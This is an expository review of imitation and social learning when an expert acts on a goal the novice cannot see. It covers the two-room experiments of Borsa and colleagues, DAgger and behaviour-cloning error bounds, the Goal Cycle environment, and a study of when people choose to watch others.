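# Hidden goal information and imitation learning: whether novices converge to expert performance

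## What it means to learn from an expert without knowing the goal

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which one agent, the novice, learns a skill from the behaviour of another agent, the expert, that already has it. In practice, the expert often acts on information the novice cannot see, such as a simulator's map, the worked answer to a problem or a person's own wishes, although much of the field assumes that both observe the same things. The novice may still come to perform as well as the expert, or it may settle at a lower level, and in some cases it surpasses the expert.

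In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) place two agents in the same two rooms, each with four corners. For every attempt, one of the eight corners is chosen at random to hold a reward. The expert knows which corner it is and can go straight there. The novice knows only that the reward is in one of the eight corners, but it can watch the expert move.

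Each attempt is an episode, a run of steps from a fresh start to an end point. At every step an agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The return is the total reward over the episode. Many authors, including Borsa and colleagues, shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, so that reaching the corner early counts for more than reaching it late. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every situation. Training adjusts the agent's policy, usually to maximize the expected return, which here is averaged over the random draw of the corner.

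The novice's difficulty in the rooms is partial observability, because it observes everything about the environment's state except which corner holds the reward. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard formal model, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which a hidden state produces the observations and the agent has to act on its history of observations and actions. From that history, the agent can in principle work out a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state. In the rooms, the belief starts at one eighth per corner. Visiting an empty corner rules that corner out, and seeing the expert cross into the far room rules out four.

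The rewarded corner is a hidden goal, meaning a fact that determines which behaviour earns reward in this episode and that the novice does not observe. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) call such a fact a context in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. Their model draws the context once, at the start of each episode, and keeps it fixed throughout. This matters because clues from different moments then all bear on the same unknown, whereas an old clue would be of little use if the goal changed at every step.

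The corner is also privileged information, meaning anything the expert acts on that the novice will lack when it acts alone. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from navigation, where designers often build the expert as a shortest-path planner that uses the connectivity graph of the whole environment.

### Ways of using an expert

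The most direct method is to copy what the expert did. In behavioural cloning, the designers record situations and the expert's action in each, then fit a model that predicts the action from the situation. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN, a driving system from Carnegie Mellon University, among the early successes. ALVINN used a small neural network, with five hidden units, to map images to driving actions. Cloning needs no reward signal, and the novice never has to act during training. But the novice learns only about situations the expert got into, which seldom include trouble if the expert is good.

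On-policy imitation deals with that drawback by putting the novice in control while it is still learning. The best-known version is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), introduced by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In the first round, as in cloning, the expert acts and the novice trains on the record. In each later round, the novice acts, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in every situation the novice reached. The novice then trains again on all the pairs of situations and expert actions collected so far. The procedure needs an expert that can answer on demand, which is much easier for a planner in a simulator than for a person.

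A novice can also learn from an expert without being told to copy it. In social learning, the novice shares an environment with the expert, trains by reinforcement learning on its own reward alone, and finds out by trial and error whether the expert's movements are useful. Borsa and colleagues, who use the term observational learning, gave their novice no bonus for following or imitating. The expert did not try to teach, and it had no effect on the novice's rewards or on how the environment responded to the novice. A novice trained this way has to discover that reward tends to turn up where the expert goes, which is hard when rewards are rare. But because its training signal is its own return, it can depart from the expert's behavior where that behavior is poor.

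The remaining approach is to infer the goal and then plan. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish how an expert solves a task from why it behaves as it does. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses the second question by estimating the reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. The novice can then use that estimate to plan for itself, possibly under conditions the expert never met. In the rooms, it would watch the expert's first few steps, work out which corners those steps are consistent with, and choose its own path.

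Borsa and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning methods usually need assumptions about the form of the reward, and that planning can magnify small errors in the reward estimate. A hidden goal adds a further difficulty, because these methods usually estimate one reward function from a whole collection of demonstrations. Here the rewarded corner changes with every episode, so the novice has to infer it afresh from a few steps of the expert's behaviour.

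### What counts as catching up

The obvious benchmark for a novice is the expert's return, and another is the return of a novice that learns alone. In the rooms, a lone novice can do no better than visit the corners by the shortest route. If every corner is equally likely to give the reward, it will try 4.5 corners on average, while the expert tries one.

The third level is the restricted optimum, the highest expected return that any policy can achieve using only what the novice observes, including what it sees of the expert. In the rooms, a novice that follows the expert arrives about a step late, so the restricted optimum nearly equals the expert's return. Without the expert, the same novice's restricted optimum drops to the value of the corner tour.

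Weihs and colleagues formalize the idea with a function $f$ that reduces the full state to what the novice observes. A policy is $f$-restricted if it acts identically in any two states that look the same under $f$, and the best of these policies is $f$-optimal. Song and colleagues measure a learner's shortfall against what they call the optimal executable policy, so that the learner isn't penalized for failing to use information it never had. The performance gap between the expert and the restricted optimum is due to the missing information, and no training method can close it. Any further gap between the restricted optimum and the novice is avoidable in principle.

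The levels have a partial order. Seeing the expert cannot lower the restricted optimum, because a novice can always ignore what it sees. Borsa and colleagues make this argument for an expert that follows a fixed policy and does not affect the novice's rewards or how the environment works. Seeing the expert can still make training harder, because the novice must learn to ignore it if it turns out to be useless. The restricted optimum cannot exceed the return of an expert that plays optimally with full information. It can exceed the return of an expert that plays badly, and a novice that trains on its own reward then has a reason to depart from the expert's example. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imitation learning in general does not aim to outdo the expert, and they treat the methods that try as exceptions.

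Swamy and colleagues measure the shortfall with the average imitation gap. Write $\pi^E$ for the expert's policy, $\pi$ for the novice's, $T$ for the number of steps in the episode, and $J$ for the expected return of a policy over those $T$ steps, averaged over the random draw of the context. Then

$$\mathrm{AIG}(\pi,T)=\frac{J(\pi^E)-J(\pi)}{T}.$$

The gap is the expert's mean reward per step minus the novice's. The paper defines the novice as matching the expert if this gap tends to zero as $T$ grows.

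A novice can meet this definition even if it performs poorly at the start of each episode. Suppose the expert earns 1 at every step, while the novice earns nothing for the 20 steps it takes to find out the goal and then earns 1 per step as well. The gap in average reward per step is 0.2 in an episode of 100 steps and 0.02 in an episode of 1,000, though the novice finishes 20 points short in both. If the novice never finds out the goal, the gap doesn't shrink as episodes get longer. This can happen through latching, in which a novice repeats its own earlier action because it mistakes that action for evidence of what the expert knew. The limit concerns longer episodes, not more training. A novice may have learned everything it can about the task and still begin each episode without knowing the goal.

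Here, "imitation gap" means the novice's shortfall in reward relative to the expert, as it does in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026). Weihs and colleagues instead use the term for the difference between the expert's policy and the policy a novice learns by imitating it, regardless of the reward either receives. They were concerned with policy averaging, in which a cloned novice learns the average of the expert's actions over all the situations it cannot tell apart. The two gaps can differ in size, since a novice that trails the expert through the rooms follows a different policy but gets almost the same return.

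### When expert and novice see the same things

A novice can fall short of the expert for reasons unrelated to any hidden goal. These reasons are easiest to see when the expert has no privileged information.

Suppose a cloned novice picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations the expert visits. After one mistake, it may reach a situation the expert never visited, where its training offers no guidance, and in the worst case every later action is wrong. In an episode of $T$ steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most $T\varepsilon$. If each wrong step loses at most 1 point, the total loss after a mistake is at most $T$, so the expected loss is at most $T^2\varepsilon$. Ross and colleagues, who credit this bound to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, note that the loss does grow quadratically in some problems. With an error rate of one in a thousand,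 the bound is 10 points for an episode of 100 steps and 90 points for one of 300.

Under on-policy correction, the error rate $\varepsilon$ refers to the situations that the novice itself reaches. Ross and colleagues compare a run in which the novice acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert then takes over with a run in which the novice acts for one more step. The extra step matters only if the novice departs from the expert's choice there, and it then adds at most $u$, the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause when the expert handles everything afterwards. Adding up the $T$ comparisons gives a bound of $uT\varepsilon$ on the novice's extra loss relative to the expert.

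If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows only linearly with $T$. If recovery is impossible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes a later, consistent result by Rajaraman and colleagues that in the worst case the loss grows quadratically even if the learner can query the expert.

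For years this contrast was the main theoretical argument for on-policy correction, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) repeats it for agents built on language models. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the argument is weaker than it looks. They used ordinary cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the novice by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action and is also used to train language models. Minimising this loss gives a maximum-likelihood estimate of the distribution of whole episodes, which let them bound the chance that novice and expert disagree anywhere in an episode.

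For $n$ recorded episodes and a deterministic expert, the shortfall in expected return is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible return and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies among which the novice chooses. The length of the episode does not appear. If the total reward stays bounded however long the episode lasts, as when a maths answer is right or wrong, length drops out altogether. If every step can pay 1, then $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows linearly, as it does under DAgger in favourable cases. Foster and colleagues also proved that no method, on-policy or otherwise, can improve on this linear growth without further assumptions about the set of policies. The older bound still stands, since it starts from an error rate per step, while theirs starts from a number of recorded episodes. In their tests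 on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the normalised shortfall of the cloned policy did not grow with the length of the episode.

One condition of this result is that the novice uses the same parameters at every step. If it learns a separate policy for each step, cloning returns to quadratic growth when every step carries a reward, and on-policy correction helps again. Randomness in the expert's choices can also bring back quadratic growth, for on-policy methods as well as cloning.

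Another condition is that the actions come from a list. A novice can match an expert's chess move exactly, but not a real number such as the torque on a joint. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the execution error of a smooth, deterministic novice can then exceed its training error by a factor exponential in $T$, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. In their construction, the novice cannot tell from the demonstrations which of two similar systems it is controlling, and the feedback that stabilises one destabilises the other. More elaborate policies avoided the problem in their simulations, including policies that commit to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines that remedy, along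 with a change in how the demonstrations are collected.

Noise in the demonstrations does comparable damage. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) considered an expert whose action at each step is replaced, with probability $\eta$, by a draw from a noise distribution, and asked what a novice needs to match the noise-free expert. If the novice learns only from recorded episodes, the number it needs grows exponentially with $T$. Clean episodes become very rare: at $\eta=0.2$, about one 31-step episode in a thousand contains no such draw. If the novice acts and the noisy expert only labels the situations the novice reaches, each noisy answer spoils only one label. The required number of rounds then grows at most with the square of $T$, provided that the novice knows the form of the noise. In their experiments, on sums of 31 numbers and on school mathematics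 problems, these on-policy methods also did better once the expert was noisy.

When the goal is hidden, the most important condition is that the novice's model can represent the expert's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when it cannot, which they call misspecification. They list partial observability, privileged information and models that are too small among its causes. Error then builds up again. If the novice is trained by cloning with the logarithmic loss, the squared distance between its distribution of episodes and the expert's can exceed that of the best available policy by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $T$. The same barrier applies to any training objective that adds up losses step by step, including the objectives that on-policy methods use.

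A small network can cause this trouble even when nothing is hidden. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) reduced it with an algorithm that queries the expert along the novice's own path but needs to model only the expert's value function, which is the expected return after each action if the expert acts from then on. That function can be much simpler than the expert's exact choices. On standard control tasks the algorithm beat both cloning and DAgger, by the widest margin when the novice's network was much smaller than the expert's. They also proved that recorded demonstrations cannot in general provide the same benefit, so the findings of Foster and colleagues do not rule out this advantage of on-policy interaction.

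Song and colleagues tested the case in which the expert sees more than the novice. They trained experts on the full state of simulated bodies, including a humanoid and a dog, and had novices imitate them using only the last three observations. Over episodes of 50 to 450 steps, the normalised shortfall of novices trained by behaviour cloning rose strongly with episode length, while that of novices trained with DAgger rose less. Foster and colleagues had found little effect of length in similar tasks where expert and novice had the same information, so Song and colleagues suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of compounding error than a shortage of demonstrations. The comparison supports this explanation but does not settle it, because the two sets of experiments had different designs.

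## Rooms with a hidden reward: a novice that follows a guide to the goal

Song and colleagues tested novices that had to reproduce an expert's actions without the information the expert used to choose them. A novice that trains on its own return does not have to copy the expert. In the two rooms of Borsa and colleagues, the novice earns reward only for reaching the correct corner, and it can follow the expert or ignore it.

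### Why the best policy cannot get worse

Borsa and colleagues split what the novice observes into two parts. One part, $s_c$, is what the novice's own actions can change, chiefly its position. The other, $s_e$, shows the expert. They assume that the two parts evolve separately:

$$\tilde P\big((s_c',s_e')\mid(s_c,s_e),a\big)=P(s_c'\mid s_c,a)\;P_{\pi^E}(s_e'\mid s_e).$$

The novice's next position depends only on its current position and its action $a$, while the expert's depends only on the expert's current position and policy $\pi^E$. Each of the $N$ equally likely corners defines a task $t$ with its own reward, and the rules of movement are the same in every task.

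A lone novice has to choose its action from $s_c$. With the expert in view, it can choose from the pair $(s_c,s_e)$. The second set of policies contains the first, since the novice can always ignore the expert, so if $V_t^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ in task $t$,

$$\max_{\pi(a\mid s_c,s_e)}\frac1N\sum_{t}V_t^{\pi}\;\ge\;\max_{\pi(a\mid s_c)}\frac1N\sum_{t}V_t^{\pi}.$$

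The inequality doesn't establish whether watching the expert helps. Watching helps as much as possible if the expert's movements identify the task, meaning that some function $\varphi$ satisfies $\varphi(s_e)=t$. The novice can then act as if it knew the corner, and it earns as much as an informed agent.

Few paths meet this condition from the first step. An expert heading for the far room looks the same at first, whichever of that room's four corners is its goal. The function may use several past observations, so the novice needs a memory or a stack of recent frames. The novice gets the full benefit only once the expert's path shows which corner is the goal.

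The argument concerns which policies exist, and reinforcement learning may still fail to find the better ones. The argument also fails if the expert can get in the novice's way. Govoni and Romanczuk (2026), in *Social-spatial dependencies for learning visual navigation*, trained simulated agents to reach a hidden patch of ground alongside up to five others, some of which walked straight to it. The trained agents took longer when more of the others walked straight to the patch, because the agents had solid bodies and the early arrivals blocked it. When Govoni and Romanczuk let the agents pass through one another, this added delay disappeared.

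*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, by the Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022), contains a short proof of a complementary result. If the novice observes the full state, keeps a separate value estimate for every state and action, and earns rewards that do not depend on the expert, then reinforcement learning gives it no reason to attend to the expert's behaviour. The novice already sees everything that determines its reward, so the expert's behaviour cannot change the value of any action.

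### How much the expert's path is worth

A novice that searches the two rooms blindly checks 4.5 corners on average, while one that follows the expert all the way checks only one. If the novice sees only which room the expert enters, it has four corners left to search and checks $(1+2+3+4)/4=2.5$ on average. Seeing the choice of room therefore saves two of the 3.5 checks that following the expert all the way would save.

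Borsa and colleagues also built levels with three and four rooms. With four candidate corners per room, blind search checks an average of 6.5 corners in the three-room level and 8.5 in the four-room level, while a novice that has seen which room the expert chose still needs only 2.5. The novice therefore saves four corners with three rooms and six with four, up from two with two rooms. Counting corners understates the difference, since a corner in another room also takes more steps to reach.

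### What the novices learned

Borsa and colleagues trained their novices with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a policy and an estimate of the expected return. They tested one version without memory and one with a small recurrent network. In the first set of experiments, the novice had a global view, a map of all the rooms from above. The four conditions varied whether the map showed the goal and whether it included the expert. Whenever the expert reached the goal, the expert reappeared at a random place and walked to the goal again, so a novice that had missed one demonstration could follow the next. The novices trained on the levels in order, from two rooms to four, and the researchers measured performance by the number of steps to the goal.

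When the goal was on the map, novices reached the same final level with or without the expert, and the expert's presence did not slow their learning. This agrees with the proof about fully observed tasks, although these novices used neural networks rather than tables.

Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, found no benefit from seeing an expert in a far richer world, a Minecraft-style survival game with 22 achievements. Their experts had more training than the novices but no hidden knowledge of a goal. Novices that could see an expert averaged 14.44 achievements per episode, and those that could not averaged 15.44, a difference within the margin of error. The expert averaged only 15.84, so novices had little to gain by watching it.

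With the goal hidden, the two novices improved at the same pace for a while. Then the one that could see the expert began to make use of the expert and finished with a clearly better policy. The gap was wider on the larger levels. With four rooms, a lone novice could not always complete the task, whereas a novice with an expert, after training on the smaller levels, completed it in nearly every episode almost from the start.

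In the second set of experiments, the novice saw only a window the size of one room, centred on its own position, so it had to stay close to the expert to learn from it. Borsa and colleagues started with a single room, where the expert didn't help even when the goal was hidden, but it did help in two rooms. Their explanation is that the novice begins to attend to the expert once the advantage over blind search is large enough, which fits the corner counts.

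In three and four rooms, novices with an expert matched or slightly beat a lone agent that could see the goal. This is less surprising given that the lone agent has only a local view, so it must search until the goal is nearby, while the expert walks towards the goal from the start. The expert therefore has privileged information even in the condition where the goal is nominally visible to everyone.

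Borsa and colleagues plot the novices' steps to the goal but not the expert's, so any judgement of whether these novices equalled the expert has to rest on how the novices behaved. They sought out the expert, got as close to it as they could and followed it to the goal. A novice that does this loses only the steps it spent catching up, so its performance ends up near the restricted optimum and not far below the expert's.

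A trained novice could also follow the expert to new goals in a nine-room layout it had never seen, without further training. The two did not need the same set of moves. When Borsa and colleagues gave the novice four diagonal moves that the expert lacked, it used them more than half the time and took shorter routes than it could have by copying the expert's actions exactly.

### When the guide disappears

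The same novices were nearly helpless alone. When Borsa and colleagues removed the expert, a trained follower walked to a goal if one was in sight. Otherwise, it stayed in its starting room and waited for the expert to appear. It had crossed these rooms many times in training but had retained little about them, because following the expert had never required it to.

The remedy was to hide the expert from the novice with a probability that rose during training. It started at 0.25, increased to 0.5 after 250,000 steps, then to 0.75 and finally to 1. When the expert is always visible, a novice gains nothing from learning to search. Once the expert is missing a quarter of the time, a novice that only waits misses the reward then, and it misses it more often at each later stage. By the end of the schedule, the novice could handle the rooms by itself.

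Borsa and colleagues give no figures for how fast it was. Masking can restore the ability to search, but a novice alone still can't do better than touring the corners if the goal is hidden.

In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) examined what a novice learns by following an expert when the rewards stay in place and could be learned. They simulated 1,000 small grid worlds. An expert accompanied the novice for ten episodes and was absent for the next ten. One type of novice favoured moves that brought it closer to the expert and learned only how valuable each action was. After the expert left, it performed worse than a comparable novice that had been alone throughout. Another type followed in the same way but also built a map of where each move leads. It kept improving and overtook all the other novices.

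Agents with identical training can also differ in how much they depend on others. In Govoni and Romanczuk's experiments, the patch never moved, so an agent could learn to find it from the walls alone. With three to five informed walkers around, about a third of the trained agents did so. Others became pure followers, which barely left their starting point when tested alone. The rest were hybrids that navigated by the walls for most of the way and relied on other agents for the final approach. If some of the walkers moved at random, followers tended to wait until another agent had visibly reached the patch before setting off. This protected them from bad guides but could make them slower overall than agents that navigated for themselves.

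### Two tasks in which copying would fail

Following an expert to a goal looks much like copying the expert, so Borsa and colleagues designed two tasks in which copying the expert's choice would be a mistake, or at best a gamble. Each task contains two fruits that look identical to the novice.

In the first task, the agents have opposite interests. One fruit gives the novice 1 point and takes 1 from the expert, and the other does the reverse. Only the expert can tell them apart. A novice that went where the expert went would lose a point every time. A novice with memory learned to see which fruit the expert was heading for and take the other one. In the formal argument, the expert's path identifies the task just as well as before, and the novice only has to respond to it with a different action.

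In the second task, the same fruit is good for both agents. Eating it earns 1 point, and eating the other loses 0.1. The expert knows no more than the novice and picks at random. After eating, the expert briefly changes colour, which reveals whether the fruit was good. The novice learned to wait for the expert to eat first and then go straight to the good fruit.

The gain from waiting is small. If each round ends with the good fruit, an agent with memory that guesses, then corrects itself after a bad guess, earns 1 point half the time and 0.9 otherwise, or 0.95 on average. A novice that waits for the expert's colour earns 1, minus any reward lost to the delay. The novice still learned the better policy through reinforcement learning, but only late in training. It also earns more than the agent it watches, because it sees the result of that agent's guess without losing points when the guess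 is wrong.

### Did the novices gain in final skill?

Two later summaries of these experiments disagree, although Ndousse worked on both. Ndousse (2020) writes in the blog post *Social learning in goal navigation tasks* that experts can make learning easier but "didn't improve the final skill of the trained novices". Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) write in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that novices with experts outperformed solitary ones, but only when the experts used information hidden from the novices.

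The first summary is wrong if skill means the return a novice earns at the end of training with the expert still present. Novices that could not see the goal learned better policies when they could see the expert, and in four rooms they completed a task that lone novices sometimes could not. Ndousse's post uses returns as a proxy for skill, and a few lines before the disputed sentence it credits Borsa and colleagues with showing that experts can lead to higher rewards.

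Some of the results fit the summary. The expert made no difference when the novice had a global view with the goal on the map. A test in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, also fits. The expert was a rolling ball, and the novice was a four-legged body that had to learn to walk. Borsa and colleagues first trained the pair in a small room where only the expert could see the goal, then moved the novice to two rooms with a new expert and a goal visible to both. The novice found the reward much sooner than one without an expert. Its progress later slowed, perhaps because the two bodies kept colliding, and once the expert was removed, both novices ended at about the same level.

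The summary is also close to the truth if skill means what the novice can do alone. The plain follower could do very little by itself, and the novice trained with masking became independent but had no reported advantage over novices that had always been alone.

Ndousse and colleagues later summarised the room experiments accurately, including those with a local view, where the expert knew the way to a goal that the novice could not yet see. The expert that changes colour is an exception, because it had no hidden information to act on and the novice still benefited from watching it.

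### When people choose to watch

The novices in the rooms lost only time by watching, and a trained follower watched whenever it could. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) charged people for watching and studied how they decide when it is worth the charge. They recruited 321 people in the United States for four experiments and kept 298 after excluding unusually low scorers. Each person played ten rounds on a grid of 12 by 11 squares.

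The player has to reach a treasure chest, which may lie behind a coloured barrier. An amulet of the same colour opens the barrier. Only one of several wizards of that colour holds it, and the player does not know which. Computer-controlled characters on the same grid pursue their own chests, and most of them know where the amulets are. At every turn the player either moves or watches one character take a step. The player loses 3 points for a move, 5 for consulting a wizard and 1 for watching. Any points left count towards a cash bonus.

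Suppose that one of two wizards has the amulet, with equal odds. One is 4 steps from the player and the other is 8. The wizards are 6 steps apart, and the chest is 5 steps from either. A player who knows that the near wizard has the amulet loses 32 points: 12 on the walk, 5 at the wizard and 15 on the way to the chest. If the far wizard has it, an informed player loses 44, so the average is 38. An uninformed player who tries the near wizard first loses 32 points half the time and 55 otherwise, an average of 43.5. Knowing the right wizard therefore saves 5.5 points on average, enough for five steps of watching.

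The experiments added complications one at a time. The first had one informed character and one chest. The second had three chests, so the character might be pursuing something that revealed nothing about the amulet. The third had two informed characters to choose between. In the fourth, one of the two characters did not know where the amulet was and had to try the wizards in turn.

Ying and colleagues compared the players with a model that infers what each character wants and knows, simulates where it will go next, and watches only if the expected saving exceeds what is lost by watching. They set the model's parameters in advance rather than fitting them to the players' choices. Across the experiments, the correlation between predicted and actual amounts of watching ranged from 0.90 to 0.95. On a stricter measure that also penalises errors in the overall amount, the model scored 0.89 out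 of 1, and three simplified versions scored 0.21 or less.

The fourth experiment gives the clearest sign that players were judging what they could learn from each character rather than simply trusting the better informed one. When there were few wizards and the uninformed character stood next to one, its next move after consulting that wizard would reveal a lot, and people watched it instead of the expert. When there were many wizards, the same move ruled out only one of many possibilities, and people watched the expert.

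The simplified models are weaker comparisons than their scores suggest. The version that ignores other characters' goals also decides only once, at the start of the round, whether to watch for a fixed period, which may explain some of its failure. All four models predicted the total cost of a round well, so the full model's advantage is in predicting when people watch and whom. The study does not establish that watching this way brought people close to an informed character's score.

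In all four experiments, people watched more than the full model predicted. The excess is larger than it appears, because the model overestimates the value of watching. It calculates the points lost by going alone as if a person always had to visit every wizard that might hold the amulet. In the example with two wizards, this gives a loss of 55 points instead of 43.5, which would make as many as 16 steps of watching seem worthwhile. Ying and colleagues suggest that people may watch out of curiosity, or may want more evidence than the reward justifies.

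## Goal Cycle: followers that fall short and followers that overtake

In one of the fruit tasks of Borsa and colleagues, the novice finished slightly ahead by letting another agent guess first. Choosing the wrong fruit lost only a tenth of a point. In 2020 Kamal Ndousse built a grid world called Goal Cycle, in which a wrong guess can lose more points than a right one earns, so a novice has much more reason to watch a skilled agent. The Cultural General Intelligence Team later made a 3D version of the task.

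Ndousse's post *Goal cycle environments* describes a 13 by 13 grid with three goal tiles and eleven pieces of clutter, all placed at random each episode. The goal tiles have numbers that no agent can see, and an agent earns rewards by cycling through them in numerical order. The first goal tile it steps on in an episode always earns 1 point. Each later one earns 1 point if it comes next in the cycle and otherwise brings a penalty, which the experimenter can set. There are $(n-1)!$ possible cycles through $n$ tiles, so three tiles have two possible cycles and four tiles have six.

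*Learning Social Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) uses a penalty of 1.5 points, as does its later version, *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse and colleagues, 2021).

In Goal Cycle, the hidden goal is the order of the tiles, and even the expert does not know it at the start. The expert steps on one tile, tries a second, and can tell from the reward or penalty which way the cycle runs. It then collects a point per tile for the rest of the roughly 250-step episode.

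Each agent sees a window of 7 by 7 tiles and moves by turning left, turning right or stepping forward. Clutter blocks sight and movement. Agents can walk through one another, so early arrivals cannot obstruct followers as they did in Govoni and Romanczuk's experiments.

An agent's colour shows how well it has been doing. Ndousse and colleagues give every agent a prestige value $c$, which starts at zero and changes with its reward $r$:

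$$c_{t+1}=\begin{cases}0.99\,c_t+r_t & \text{if } r_t\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent's colour is a mixture of red and blue, with a blue share of $1/(1+e^{-c})$, where $c$ rises with each reward. One reward takes the blue share to 73 per cent, and three in quick succession take it to about 94. Further rewards hardly change the colour, so it cannot distinguish a good agent from a slightly better one. But a single penalty resets $c$ to zero, so an observer can see whether the agent's latest guess was right.

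Ndousse and colleagues started their experts at a low penalty and raised it in stages, because a high penalty discourages exploration. An agent that walks from tile to tile without knowing the order is right half the time, so with a penalty of 1.5, each visit after the first changes its score by $0.5\times1-0.5\times1.5=-0.25$ points on average. It soon learns to take its first point and avoid the other tiles. With a penalty of 0.5, it gains an average of 0.25 points per visit, and an agent that keeps visiting tiles can discover that some sequences score higher than others. In one run, an agent trained for 81,920 episodes at a penalty of 0.5 and then continued at 1.0.

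### A novice that could not see the tiles

Ndousse first tried a simpler world, a cluttered grid with a single goal. The blog post *Social learning in goal navigation tasks* reports that novices trained there alongside two experts did no better than novices trained alone, averaged over five trials. The novices could solve the task on their own, and they were seldom near enough to an expert to learn from it. In Goal Cycle, novices are more likely to meet experts, because they quickly learn to walk to a first tile and the experts walk between the same tiles.

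In the Goal Cycle experiment, two experts saw the tiles as usual, but Ndousse removed them from the novice's view, so the novice lacked their positions as well as their order. The novice developed "a very robust following behavior" but did not reach the experts' level. The account consists of one paragraph and some videos and doesn't give returns or the number of runs, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

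The rules of the game do not support Ndousse's explanation that the novice could not equal the experts because it could only follow them.

A follower that stays two steps behind the leader collects every reward two steps late, but the delay does not accumulate. By the end of the episode, it has missed only what the leader collected in the last two steps. Two random tiles on this grid are seven to nine steps apart, or about ten counting turns, so the follower misses roughly a fifth of a reward on average in an episode that offers about two dozen.

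Losing sight of the leader is more serious. The novice's window covers 49 of the 169 tiles, clutter hides some of those, and the novice misses out on a full point each time it fails to follow the leader from one goal to the next. It also has to find an expert first. Because it cannot see the goals, it may step on one out of order and be penalized.

A follower can also avoid a penalty, depending on when it joins. If it misses the leader's first tile and catches up on the way to the second, that second tile is its first of the episode and earns it 1 point whichever tile it is, while the leader is guessing and gets $-0.25$ points on average. From then on both agents know or follow the right order. The leader has earned 0.75 points on average from its first two tiles and the follower has earned 1, a lead of 0.25 that is about as large as what the follower loses by lagging two steps behind. A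 follower that is there from the first tile incurs the same penalties as its leader, and one that misses the first two tiles starts 0.75 points behind on average.

So a pure follower can roughly match its leader if it joins at the right moment and keeps up. After one full circuit, the novice has received a reward at all three tiles, and if it has memory, it could then walk the circuit without a leader. The restricted optimum in this experiment is therefore close to the experts' return. Late starts and lost contact are more likely causes of the shortfall than following itself, although it is not clear from Ndousse's short account how much each contributed.

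### The price of guessing first

A novice that can see the tiles can do better by taking the point for its own first tile and watching whether an expert turns bluer or red after trying two tiles in a row. With three tiles, that one observation determines the whole cycle.

Let $N$ be the number of goal tiles an expert reaches in an episode. It earns 1 point at the first and $-0.25$ on average at the second. If it makes no further mistakes, its expected return is

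$$1-0.25+(N-2)=N-1.25.$$

An expert's first guess is wrong half the time, so the penalty lowers its score by 0.75 points on average. The wrong visit also takes up time in which the expert could have earned a point, which lowers the average by another 0.5. If the expert visits $N$ tiles and a novice waits, never errs and visits $m$ fewer, the novice earns $N-m$ points. Waiting therefore gives a higher average score if $m$ is less than 1.25. If a wrong visit took no time, $m$ would have to be less than 0.75.

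If the novice and expert reach their first tiles together, the novice must wait about as long as it takes to travel between two tiles. It loses 1 point by waiting and ends up 0.25 points ahead of the expert. If an expert is already further along, the wait is shorter and the advantage is greater, but the advantage cannot exceed 1.25 points out of about 24, or roughly 5 per cent. A novice that beats its experts by more than that must be exploiting their avoidable errors.

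With a penalty $p$, guessing loses $(1+p)/2$ points on average, so waiting for one stretch is worthwhile only if $p$ is greater than 1. Ndousse and colleagues trained some novices with no penalty, which gave them no incentive to learn from the experts. On a grid with four goal tiles, these novices later performed much like agents that had learned the three-tile task alone. That fits the calculation, since guessing loses only 0.5 points on average when there is no penalty.

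### Why an unrewarded demonstration leaves no trace

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not lead novices in Goal Cycle to wait and watch. Ndousse and colleagues explain why with a smaller example. A locked door divides a room, and the only reward is on the far side. An agent has to fetch a key to open the door, which closes again behind it. The novice has never managed this. It then sees an expert open the door, which it would rarely do itself through random moves, but it does not reach the reward.

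Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,R_t,$$

where $R_t$ is the discounted total of the rewards the novice receives after step $t$. The first factor says how to make the chosen action more likely, and the second says how strongly to do so. In the episode with the open door, the novice receives no reward, so every $R_t$ is zero and the whole sum is zero. The parameters stay as they were, exactly as if the expert had not been there.

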